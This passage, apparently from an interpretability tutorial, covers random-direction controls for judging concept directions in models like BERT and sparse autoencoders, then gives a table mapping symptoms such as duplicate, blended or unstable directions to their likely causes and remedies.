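Studies of whether people can recognise a concept need random directions as a control. Random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons, and the 2019 user study by Yeh and colleagues did not include this control. Automatic descriptions can also make nearly random directions look meaningful. A language model described features and then used the descriptions to predict where the features were active. It was right 90 per cent of the time for a fully trained sparse autoencoder and 88 per cent for one whose decoder had stayed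 near its random starting values.

An intervention test cannot rule out side effects on concepts it doesn't measure. A good result applies only to the concepts, inputs and edit strengths tested.

### From symptoms to remedies

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so it helps to look at the examples before changing the training objective.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
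| **Duplicates:** two directions have a high cosine and the same top examples | The penalty uses the average cosine, which is weak in large sets, or there are more directions than concepts | Penalise each direction's highest cosine; delete or restart one of the pair; keep both if they are values of one quantity, such as hues |
| **Blends:** one direction responds to two concepts | The concepts occur together in the data, the set is too small, or the SAE has too few active features | Add examples of each concept alone; fit labelled concepts jointly; try a larger dictionary or more active features |
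| **Directions without examples:** the nearest patches are no closer than random ones, or have nothing in common | The separation penalty is too strong, or K doesn't suit the concept's frequency | Lower the penalty's weight; adjust K; restrict directions to mixtures of real activations; delete directions that still match nothing |
| **Lost accuracy:** the head does much worse on rebuilt activations | There are too few directions, the regulariser is too strong, or the decoder needs more training | Add directions; lower both weights; train the decoder longer with the directions fixed |
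| **Instability:** a new random seed gives different directions | Training was too short, too many features are active, or several sets of axes fit the same subspace | Train longer; try fewer active features; pool the directions that recur; treat the subspace as one concept with several dimensions |
| **Side effects:** changing one concept changes others | The direction is tilted towards a correlated concept, or a reading direction is doing the writing | Fit the concepts jointly; use separate reading and writing directions with a bi-orthogonality penalty |
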